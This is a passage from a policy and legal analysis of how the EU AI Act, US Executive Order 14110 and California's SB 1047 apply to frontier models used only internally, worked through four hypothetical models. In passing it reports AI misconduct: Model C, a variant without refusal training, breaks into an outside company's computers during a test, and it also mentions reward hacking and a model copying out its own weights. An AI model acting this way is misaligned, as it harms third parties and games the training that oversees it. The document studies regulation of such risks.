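The proposal treats unapproved internal use as a violation, so Model B would need a card even though the company never sold it. Model D would not need one if it stayed below the compute threshold. The proposal acknowledges that a compute threshold may be inadequate, but for the opposite reason, that it may cover safe models too.

A Training Authorization goes further than the drug precedent, since chemists don't need an IND to create a molecule. The nuclear construction permit is a closer precedent. *Certified Safe* gives a reason for starting early that doesn't depend on either precedent: someone could steal a dangerous model during development, so waiting until release to secure it might be too late.

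An approval regime also needs a standard that a model can pass or fail. *Certified Safe* lists, among the main obstacles, the difficulty of specifying everything a model must satisfy before deployment and of designing reliable experiments to check it. Certificates for models used in-house face a further problem. Kwon and Casper argue that if a model can call on other AI systems, change the code they depend on and start new training runs, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. A certificate for Model B might describe a system that no longer exists a month later, whereas the design an aircraft regulator certifies stays much the same from one plane to the next.

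These objections apply mainly to the deployment card. The Training Authorization includes uncertain estimates of future capabilities, but otherwise depends on the size of the run, the timetable and the security of the site. The developer can describe these, and the regulator can check them, before any model exists.

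## The EU AI Act between market entry and the whole life of the model

The EU AI Act requires no license to train a model, but one of its duties can fall due before a large training run begins. The Act regulates both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained network. A system is what people use, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, and it combines a model with an interface, tools and permission to act. Much of the argument over models that stay in-house depends on this distinction.

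The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the rules on models bind providers, meaning companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the market under their own name. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold.

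The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission, which enforces the rules on models through its AI Office, will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### What the articles cover

Article 2(1) lists whom the Act covers, and three of its branches matter most for models that stay in-house. Branch (a) covers providers, wherever they are based, that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the Union market or put AI systems into service there. Branch (b) covers deployers in the Union, meaning anyone there who uses an AI system under their own authority. Branch (c) covers providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the Union.

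Article 3(9) and (10) define placing on the market much as ordinary product law does. It is the first supply, as part of a commercial activity, of a system or model for distribution or use on the Union market, even if nobody pays. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as the supply of an AI system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union".

A system built for its developer's own use comes under the Act fairly easily. For example, an insurer that builds a system to price its policies puts it into service by supplying it to its own staff in the Union for that work, even if the insurer never sells it. But the definition of putting into service in Article 3(11) covers only systems, and Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that Article 2(1) doesn't mention putting a *model* into service. A developer that runs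 a bare model in-house can therefore argue that it has placed nothing on the market and so isn't a provider. Article 3(63) supports this argument, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market entry.

Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market, so the duties for models apply too. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles, and courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. It also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, given the harm they could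 do. A frontier developer that relied on the exemption would therefore have to explain why it applies to a model above 10^25 FLOP.

Bringing only the system under the Act would have limited effect, because the Act's strictest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists these uses: safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and sensitive areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, hiring, credit scoring and policing. A tool that writes code for AI researchers will usually fall outside these categories. Amendments of July 2026 also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The Act deals with large-scale accidents through its duties for models with systemic risk, so the link in Recital 97 matters more than the own-use rule by itself.

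### The two research exclusions

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models, and their output, if they were specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

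Kwon and Casper see a tension between the exclusion in Article 2(8) and the definition of putting into service, which expressly includes a developer's own use. Pistillo thinks the provisions are consistent, because the exclusion covers only the time before any deployment and so ends when the developer's own staff start using the system. On his interpretation, it would exempt a test like Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, but not the staff use that followed. He concedes that it is unclear whether the exclusion covers all work before deployment, including pre-training and post-training, or only some of it.

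Article 2(6) is the harder exemption for Model B, which only helps develop other models. Pistillo reads it narrowly because of the word "sole", and because Recital 25 says that any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act. The recital treats "product-oriented" research separately, and that research is exempt only until the company puts the resulting system into service or places it on the market. He concludes that scientific research must mean something other than product development.

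The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, so he borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. In REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can take place in a pilot plant or at full production scale. He draws two tests from this, scale and purpose. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it would count as scientific, as would training a model to study its internal workings. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently or to fix weaknesses in current AI systems would be product-oriented.

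The analogy is helpful but has limits, several of which Pistillo points out himself. Particle physics is scientific research on an enormous scale. In EU data protection law, scientific research is a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded work. The purpose of research is also hard to determine. If an in-house model discovers a new way for networks to learn, the work looks like basic science until the company uses the discovery to train its next product.

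The words "AI systems or AI models" are also ambiguous. A company could build a system specifically for scientific research around its own general-purpose model. Pistillo leaves open whether the exclusion would then cover the system, the model or both.

The exclusions can stop applying to academics sooner than they expect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face may become liable under the Act. A university team that posts a model online could therefore have duties that a company avoids by not releasing its model.

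### A lifecycle that begins before release

Under Recital 97, the duties for models apply once a provider places the model on the market. But under other recitals, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, and where appropriate secure the model, along its "entire lifecycle". The European Commission considers this lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, although smaller experiments may come first. The lifecycle includes all the provider's later development of the model, and a fine-tuned version is still legally the same model.

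The duty to notify the Commission can arise even earlier. Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The reasoning in Recital 112 is that companies plan large training runs and allocate the computing power in advance, so they know roughly how much they will use. The Commission therefore asks providers to estimate the total before starting the large run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two-week period begins, and the notice may be due before the run starts. If it doesn't, the provider must keep monitoring how much computation it uses and expects to use.

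The notice need only give the amount of computation to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. A provider can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it can't base that argument on safeguards it has added or plans to add. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider.

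One reading of the Act is that market entry determines whether it covers a model, and the lifecycle determines how much of the model's history the duties then cover. Ordinary product law works this way, since a manufacturer's technical file describes design work from long before the sale. This reading explains the documentation duty, but not how a developer can owe a notice in January about a model that it won't place on the market until December. If the notice became binding only on release, the deadline of two weeks after planning would be pointless.

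A better answer is that the early duties apply when a company is planning or training a model, but only if it intends to supply that model to others. The European Commission took this approach when the rules began to apply in August 2025. It expected companies to notify it within two weeks if they had trained, were training or were planning to train a model with systemic risk "with a view to placing the model on the market".

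The guidelines do not address a model with no planned release. The phrase "with a view to" and the definition of a provider as someone who places a model on the market both suggest that the developer of such a model has no duty to notify. But the phrase occurs in paragraphs about the transition in 2025, and the Commission doesn't repeat it in its general explanation of the notification duty. Intention is also a weak basis for a duty, because a company may not have decided what to do with a model when it allocates the chips, and an outsider can hardly check what the company intends.

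The Commission does treat some unreleased models as placed on the market. Eight of its nine examples of placing a model on the market are familiar, such as offering the model through a cloud service or a mobile app. In the ninth, a company uses the model in internal processes that either are essential to something it supplies to others or affect the rights of people in the Union. A bank that decides loan applications with a model it never sells would be a clear case, because the decisions affect applicants' rights. Recital 97 makes an exception for internal use that meets neither condition.

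Whether the example applies to a model that writes code for its successors depends on the meaning of "essential". A narrow interpretation would cover only models that keep a service running, such as one that filters every customer's requests. A broader one would also cover models that the company needed to build the product. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code. Such a company would struggle to call its coding model inessential to its products, but it could still argue that the products would run without it. The Commission says only that each case needs its own assessment.

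### Four arguments for covering internal use

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sets out four ways to interpret Article 2(1) so that it includes internal use.

| Part of Article 2(1) | How it could include internal use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Putting systems into service | The developer supplies a system for its own use in the Union | Mentions systems only, so it needs Recital 97 to bring in the model |
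| (a) Placing systems on the market | Use in the developer's own business counts as commercial activity | Strains the ordinary meaning of "market" |
| (b) Deployers in the Union | The developer's staff in the Union use the system | Does not cover use elsewhere |
| (c) Output used in the Union | A developer abroad sends the system's output to its staff in the Union | Depends on the output reaching the Union |

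The first argument follows the wording of the Act most closely, because the definition includes own use. The second relies on the Blue Guide, the handbook on product rules, and on a 2023 EU regulation on another subject. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and the regulation includes use in a trader's own business. He argues that no sale is necessary, since supply can be free of charge. He admits that this would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

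Pistillo supports his second argument with the Commission's example of internal processes, but he quotes only the phrase "used for internal processes" and leaves out the condition that the processes must be essential to a product or service or affect people's rights. The Commission would not have needed that condition if every use in a developer's own business counted as placing on the market. The full example therefore counts more against his argument than for it.

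The third and fourth arguments depend on where people use the system or its output. An American developer with an office in Paris becomes a deployer in the Union when engineers there use its in-house coding agent. If the agent runs only in California but the Paris engineers use its research results, branch (c) could apply. If nobody in the Union uses the system or its output, none of the four arguments works. Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union" and "on the Union market".

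### The objection about models, and the replies

The most serious objection to including internal use is that Article 2(1)(a) covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Legislators wrote "putting into service" for systems but not for models, presumably on purpose.

In the first of three replies, Pistillo repeats that placing on the market might include use in the developer's own business, though he accepts that courts may disagree. His second, more persuasive reply is that companies rarely use a bare model for real work. To write code or run experiments, a model needs tools, data and access to computers, and connecting it to these makes it part of a system. Under Recital 97, the model counts as placed on the market when the company puts that system into service. Apollo Research gives this as the "one main reason" in its summary of the memorandum.

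His third reply is that the objection would lead to an odd result. The Act would cover in-house systems built on narrow, weaker models, but not those built on the most capable models, which pose the greater risk. He acknowledges that this result could be defended on the ground that the Act generally requires less of model providers than of system providers.

The second reply depends on how far a recital can affect the meaning of an article. Pistillo cites a Court of Justice ruling that a recital may "cast light on" the interpretation of a rule. But he rejects Recital 109's apparent exemption for anyone who merely *uses* a model for scientific research, because a recital can't depart from the articles. A developer could object on the same ground that Recital 97 extends Article 2(1)(a) to models that nobody has placed on any market. His best answer would be that the Act doesn't fully explain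 what "making available" means for a model inside a system, so the recital clarifies the article without changing it. The Commission repeats this part of Recital 97 in its guidelines, which makes his argument stronger in practice than it might be in court.

The exception for purely internal processes is a bigger problem. Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote, but the law firm Weil gives it much more weight. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* answers "Generally, no" to the question of whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. That answer applies if the model isn't essential for a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. It is a sensible summary for most companies but incomplete for a frontier developer, because the recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This could mean that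 the exception never applies to such models, or only that they owe the extra duties once the Act covers them for some other reason.

By September 2026 the question had a practical example. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) begins with OpenAI's report on the break-in at Hugging Face, in which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, and asks whether the Act applies to such a model. She argues that the question matters especially if AI systems come to create new versions of themselves without human help, because that would often count as internal deployment. She concludes that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act, so companies can't assume that keeping a model in-house keeps it out of scope. This warning about legal risk is more cautious than a claim that the Act definitely applies, and it is hard to dispute,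 since even Weil's "generally, no" comes with conditions that a frontier developer may fail to meet.

### What the Code of Practice requires, and when

A company can show that it meets its duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission, a company that doesn't follow it must show compliance another way and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

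Several of the Code's safety measures apply before release. Kwon and Casper note that signatories must have a safety and security framework before they place the model on the market. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the lifecycle, which expressly includes development. Under Measure 4.2, which Pistillo quotes, they may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Code's glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. So if the Act covers a model, a developer that finds its risks unacceptable halfway through training is supposed to stop.

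This is the closest EU law comes to a brake on training, but the developer controls it. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can define their own thresholds for acceptable risk. Companies must reassess a model when its capabilities change significantly, but they decide what counts as significant.

The AI Office gets the detailed evidence only at release, in what the Code calls a Model Report. Kwon and Casper conclude that in-house systems need only high-level policy documents, while systems released to outsiders need detailed assessments of their capabilities. This is a fair description of what the regulator receives, but it somewhat understates what the company must do, because Measure 4.2 also requires the company to make a decision about risk before using a covered model itself.

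Pistillo shows that the Model Report must describe how the company has used the model so far, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The AI Office could therefore learn from a report on a model for sale that an unreleased model is helping to build the next version of that product. This would partly solve the problem of detection, but the description need only be general, and the unreleased model may already have been in use for a long time when the report arrives.

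The Code also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. If the Act covers an in-house model like Model B, its developer would have to test for the ability that makes the model valuable to the company.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its powers include requesting information, evaluating models, and requiring a provider to correct problems or reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

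Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can evaluate models before their release. This is consistent with the guidelines, in which the Commission expects to request access for evaluations throughout the lifecycle and encourages companies to cooperate informally during training. But if a company has no plans to release a model, the Commission would first have to show that the Act covers it. The power to restrict or recall a product would also be of little use, since the company has put nothing on sale, though a fine or an order to reduce risks could still work.

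Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that the AI Office used one of its powers on August 24. But the main questions of scope stayed open. In a September briefing, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) wrote that many of the issues most important to providers "remain unclear", despite new guidelines, codes of practice and consultations.

### Models A, B and C under the Act

Model A is the easiest case if its training exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the developer always planned to sell it in the Union. The release clearly makes the developer a provider. On the Commission's interpretation, the developer should have notified it before the large training run and assessed the risks during the six months of staff use, and the Model Report should describe that use. These early duties are less certain than the duties at release because they rest on guidelines that no court has to follow. The rules are also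 untested for a developer that cancels the sale in the fifth month. It might argue that it never became a provider, even though it had planned to sell the model until then.

Model B's duties depend first on where the model came from. If the developer made it by further training a model that it already sells in the Union, Model B would share that model's lifecycle and duties, even though no customer ever uses it, because the Commission's guidelines count everything after the large pre-training run as the same model. But the Commission seems to have written this rule for successive versions of a product, and a developer might contest it for a version that it keeps permanently in-house.

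If Model B had its own pre-training run, it is uncertain whether the Act covers it. The best argument for coverage is that staff in the Union use it inside a working system, which Recital 97 treats as placing the model on the market. The developer could reply that the model is used only for scientific research, or only for internal processes. The first reply is weak if Model B's work goes into future products. The second depends on what "essential" means and on whether the exception covers models with systemic risk. If the developer confined both the model and its output to the United States, the Act would probably not apply. Code that Model B wrote for a product sold in Europe might count as output used in the Union, but that too is untested.

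Whether the Act covers Model C, the variant without refusal training that affects an outside company's computers during a test, also depends on the model's origin. If a version of the same model is on sale in the Union, the Commission would treat Model C as part of that model's lifecycle, and the duty to report serious incidents should apply. If the developer has released no version, Article 2(8) may exclude the test from the Act. The exception for testing in real-world conditions might bring the test back under the Act, but the developer would argue that it intended the test to stay in a closed environment.

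Even if the Act covers Model C, the developer may not have to report the accident. The European Commission treats serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as reportable, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the company. That language fits an attack on the developer better than an attack by its model on someone else. An attack by the model might still qualify if it led to one of the harms that the Act lists as serious incidents. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

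## The start of training as the trigger: Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duty to notify the authorities before training probably depends on whether it intends to supply the model to others. Neither Executive Order 14110 nor California's SB 1047 included that condition. The order directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report large training runs, including planned ones. SB 1047 would have required safety measures before training began. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but both are still worth studying as examples of reporting and safety duties that apply during development.

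### What companies had to report

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) published it two days later. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. A dual-use foundation model is a large, broad model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Developers can't know whether a model will meet this definition before they train it, which is presumably why the duty covered potential models.

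A company had to describe its current and planned training, including how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. It also had to state who owned and held the model's weights and how it kept them secure. Under the same continuing duty, once it had developed a model, it had to report how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was due to write guidance for such tests. Until that guidance was available, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

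Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The past tense did not suit a duty to report planned training, and the department later corrected the wording.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' existence, location and total computing power, even if they were not training anything. The requirement covered clusters in a single data center with fast connections between the machines and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days, although real training runs never reach the theoretical maximum. A cluster a tenth of that size could perform as many operations in four months or more without its owner having to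 report the hardware. The cluster threshold gave almost no warning of dangerous biological models, since a cluster a thousandth of the size could pass 10^23 operations in the same 12 days.

The cluster reports would have weakened the best argument for a market-entry trigger, which is that authorities can see a sale but not an unsold model. A data center is easier to find than a model, and officials who know its owner know whom to ask about training. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on the companies' computers.

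The legal basis for section 4.2 of the executive order was the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Commerce Department relied on a provision that lets the president demand reports, records and testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Biden could therefore impose the reporting duty without a new vote in Congress, but the provision concerns collecting information, and section 4.2 gave nobody the power to stop a training run.

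### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The department used the order at least once, on January 26, 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The answers are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the government learned from them.

In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have had to send a notice every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The same requirement would have applied to acquiring a large computing cluster. The proposal tripled the order's minimum connection speed for such clusters and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data center. The department planned a separate survey for biological models.

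The notice due on April 15, for example, would have covered everything planned until October 15. A company that planned well ahead would have reported a run between three and six months before starting it. But a company that decided on a run on April 20 and began it in May could have waited until July 15 to report it, by which time training might be well advanced. The proposal therefore required regular reports on training runs but didn't guarantee that the government would hear of each run before it began.

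The department would then have asked for details of training plans, security, weights and red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one, and could have asked for more time to clarify. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

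This duty was light. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all the new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the survey. Split among 15 companies, that is roughly 330 hours each, which would cost very little compared with a frontier training run.

The department's reasons were mostly industrial. It wanted to know whether the government needed to stimulate the development of certain models, whether military contractors could rely on them, and whether they were secure against attack. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use such models as weapons. An official can accept the first reason without believing that training is dangerous, so there are more grounds for requiring a report at the planning stage than for imposing a safety duty then.

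The proposal also applied to universities and other non-profit bodies, and had no revenue test. Its definition of training included later runs such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the threshold applied to "any AI model training run". The proposal did not make clear whether a company had to add up the computation of several runs on one model. If the company did not have to, it could have used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and as many again for post-training with nothing to report.

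### From mandatory reports to a voluntary review

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. The proposed rule, written by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), had cited the order as part of its authority. The department does not appear to have finished the rule, and one tracker still lists it as a proposal with no effective date.

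Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, shifted the federal government's focus from training to release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days before they go to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

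The 2026 order also sets coverage differently, directing officials to use a classified benchmark of cyber capability to determine whether a system is a "covered frontier model". The benchmark may be a better guide to danger than the size of a training run, but officials can only test a model that exists. A law that applies from the planning stage has to use something the company knows in advance, usually the amount of computation, despite its weaknesses as a measure of danger.

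### SB 1047 before training

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, went further than either federal order. It passed both chambers in late August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

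| When the duty would have bound | What the developer would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Before initial training | Protect the model against theft and misuse; be able to carry out a full shutdown; adopt and publish a safety and security protocol |
| Before first use beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, and before making the model available to the public or for commercial use | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm; record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them; take reasonable care over safeguards and over tracing harm to the model |
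| Within 30 days after that first use or release | Send the state attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general |
| Every year | Review its procedures and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor |

"Critical harm" meant disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

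A full shutdown meant stopping the covered model's training and shutting down every copy and derivative the developer controlled. It did not include copies held by others, so a developer couldn't have been at fault for failing to shut down weights it had published. The bill required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to describe in writing the conditions under which they would do so. They also had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill generally left the decision to the developer, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an order.

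OpenAI chose and planned its partial two-week pause in August 2026, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to stop everything promptly.

The security duty has to start early because of the risk of theft during development, the reason *Certified Safe* gives. The shutdown duty also has to start early, because designing the controls after a run has gone wrong would be too late. Neither duty depends on knowing what the finished model will be able to do.

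The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. They would have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's resources. They would have had to give the attorney general their records on request, but not to alert the authorities unprompted. A developer with its own data center would have had no outside supplier to check on it.

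SB 1047 did not settle what happens when a training run grows past the compute threshold after it starts. Suppose a company plans a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, likes the results, and continues past 10^26. It has then trained a covered model without meeting the bill's pre-training requirements, which did not apply when it began. The bill had no equivalent of the EU's instruction to keep monitoring total compute, so a cautious developer would have had to comply before starting any run that might plausibly exceed 10^26 operations.

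### SB 1047 before internal use

The second set of duties, in section 22603(b), would have applied to internal use even if the developer never released the model. The developer would have had to meet them before using the model for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model" or to compliance with the law. Making the model available for public or commercial use would have been a separate trigger. A developer would therefore have had to assess an unreleased model before its engineers used it to write code for the company's products. Section 22603(c) would have prohibited this use if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable critical harm.

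The word "exclusively" also means that use only partly for evaluation, such as staff use of the early Claude Opus 4.6 snapshots, would have required a prior assessment.

The bill is less clear about a model that helps train its successor. The text refers to *the* covered model, which in context most naturally means the one the developer is using, so automated AI research would probably have triggered the assessment. But the developer could argue that this use relates to training a covered model, the successor, and a court might have had to decide.

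Some of the later duties were weaker for a model that stayed in-house. Developers had to keep the protocol and test records for as long as the model was available for commercial, public or foreseeably public use, plus five years. If a model never became available, it is unclear when that period would begin or end. The annual statement of compliance applied only while the model remained in, or available for, commercial or public use. A company's use of a model within its own business might count as commercial, but the bill didn't specify this. Neither the first statement, due within 30 days, nor the annual audit depended on commercial or public use.

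### What a plan written before training can contain

The safety and security protocol had to specify the developer's protections, a procedure for testing the model, and the conditions for a full shutdown. It had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. It also had to explain how the tests addressed later modifications and the possibility that someone could use the model to create another covered model in a dangerous way. The legislature thus considered AI that helps build AI two years before it became a leading concern in the debate over internal use.

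A developer can write much of this before it has a model. It knows who will have access to the weights, which senior manager is responsible, and who can stop the run. It can choose the tests and how often to run them during training, and commit in advance to a response. For example, it might promise to keep a model away from networked computers if tests can't rule out that the model can attack well-protected systems. OpenAI could have made such a promise about Astra before training it, without knowing that the model would reach that level.

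A developer can't produce test results, or proof that its safeguards hold, until the model exists. Before training, it may not even know what to test for. Even during training, Anthropic couldn't tell what Claude Mythos Preview's reward hacking meant for real use. SB 1047 mostly respected this limit. It would have required a testing procedure before training and an actual assessment before use.

SB 1047 required the protocol to specify protections that, if successfully implemented, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer can hardly promise that about a model much more capable than any before it. The bill allowed developers to change their protocols and gave them 30 days to publish a materially modified version. But it required a review only once a year, and Mythos Preview went from first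 staff use to limited release in about six weeks. A developer could have met the review schedule and still used an outdated protocol throughout the weeks that mattered most.

Such plans could also become boilerplate. A company that trains several similar models could reuse the same text with new dates. That would do little harm in the sections on security and shutdown, which should be much the same each time, but it would defeat the purpose of the section on testing.

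### Reporting compared with acting

Section 4.2 of Biden's order required companies to report their security measures and red-team results, but it did not require them to change anything, even if the results were alarming. A company with poor security could comply by describing that security accurately. SB 1047 would have required the same company to improve its security before training and not to use a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

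A duty to act is harder to enforce than a duty to report. An official checking a quarterly report mostly needs to know whether it is complete and true. SB 1047 used words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" throughout, so after an accident a court would have had to judge whether precautions chosen before training were reasonable given what the developer knew at the time. The bill listed considerations for that judgment, including how the developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors.

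A mistaken forecast also matters less when the duty is only to report. If a company tells the Commerce Department that it will start a training run in June and then cancels it, nobody loses much. But if the company builds expensive safeguards for a model it expects to be dangerous and the model turns out to be mediocre, it has wasted the money.

SB 1047 was milder than this suggests. No official had to approve the protocol. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, described the required safeguards as mostly a matter of having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That description understates the ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it fits most of the developer's duties before training. The bill's largest fines, up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation, applied only if the violation caused death, injury, damage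 or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer failed to write a protocol and nothing went wrong, the more likely remedy was a court order.

The two designs would have worked well together. In most cases, the Commerce Department would have known in advance that a run was coming and where the hardware was. California would have required precautions, which the department could not do, but would have received no forecast of the company's training over the next six months.

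### Newsom's veto

The veto of SB 1047 gives critics of early duties only limited support. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's status threshold, not to duties that begin before training. He identified the main question as whether to base regulation on a model's cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so a law about only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". This objection would apply equally to a law that covered the same models from the day of their release.

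His second objection has more to do with the trigger. The bill ignored whether a company deployed an AI system in a high-risk environment or used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He complained that it instead applied strict standards to even basic functions "so long as a large system deploys it". Nobody fully knows a general-purpose model's uses when training starts, since customers will find many of them later. Legal duties that depended on the setting would therefore have to begin when someone put the model to use, as they do for the high-risk systems listed in the EU AI Act.

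That approach suits a model that screens job applicants better than one that automates AI research, because any danger the second poses comes from what it can do and what it can connect to.

Newsom wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state should have "proactive guardrails" based on evidence about how AI was developing. These positions are compatible with legal duties that begin during development. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold he had criticized but dropped the duty to complete a protocol before each training run.

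### Models A to D under the two designs

Both the Commerce proposal and SB 1047 would have covered Model A from the start of training if the training exceeded 10^26 operations and, for SB 1047, met the bill's cost threshold. Staff use the model for six months before it is sold. The Commerce proposal would not have required the developer to report this use, though officials could have asked about the model's safety after the developer reported the training run. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required the developer to assess the model before staff began using it.

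Model B shows the advantage of starting duties at training, because the main duties in both designs did not depend on release or revenue. Under the federal proposal, the government would have learned of Model B's training run, and probably of the successors it helped to build, since each large run required a new notice. It would not automatically have learned what Model B did during its two years of work. SB 1047 would have required a protocol before training and, on the stronger reading, an assessment before Model B began its research. Its ban on unreasonable risk would then have applied for as long as the company used the model. If the developer had made Model B by lightly fine-tuning an existing model, the federal proposal might not have covered it, because the new run would have been too small to report.

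Model C affects an outside company's computers during a test. Section 4.2 and the Commerce proposal contained no duty to report accidents, so officials might not have learned of this one until they next asked for red-team results. SB 1047 did not require an assessment before a reasonable evaluation, though the attorney general could have argued that a test with access to outside computers was not reasonable. The bill's security and shutdown duties would already have applied, as would its duty to report incidents within 72 hours, which had no exception for testing.

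The accident would have counted as an incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A developer might argue that a break-in at one company falls far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The attorney general could reply that a model able to break into one company without being asked is more likely to attack a power grid.

Many of SB 1047's duties might not have applied to variants like Model C. The bill extended these duties to derivatives of a covered model, but it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and removing a model's refusals can cost far less. The variant might still have qualified as a copy "combined with other software", which describes most models that can act on a computer, but the legislature probably didn't intend coverage to depend on that.

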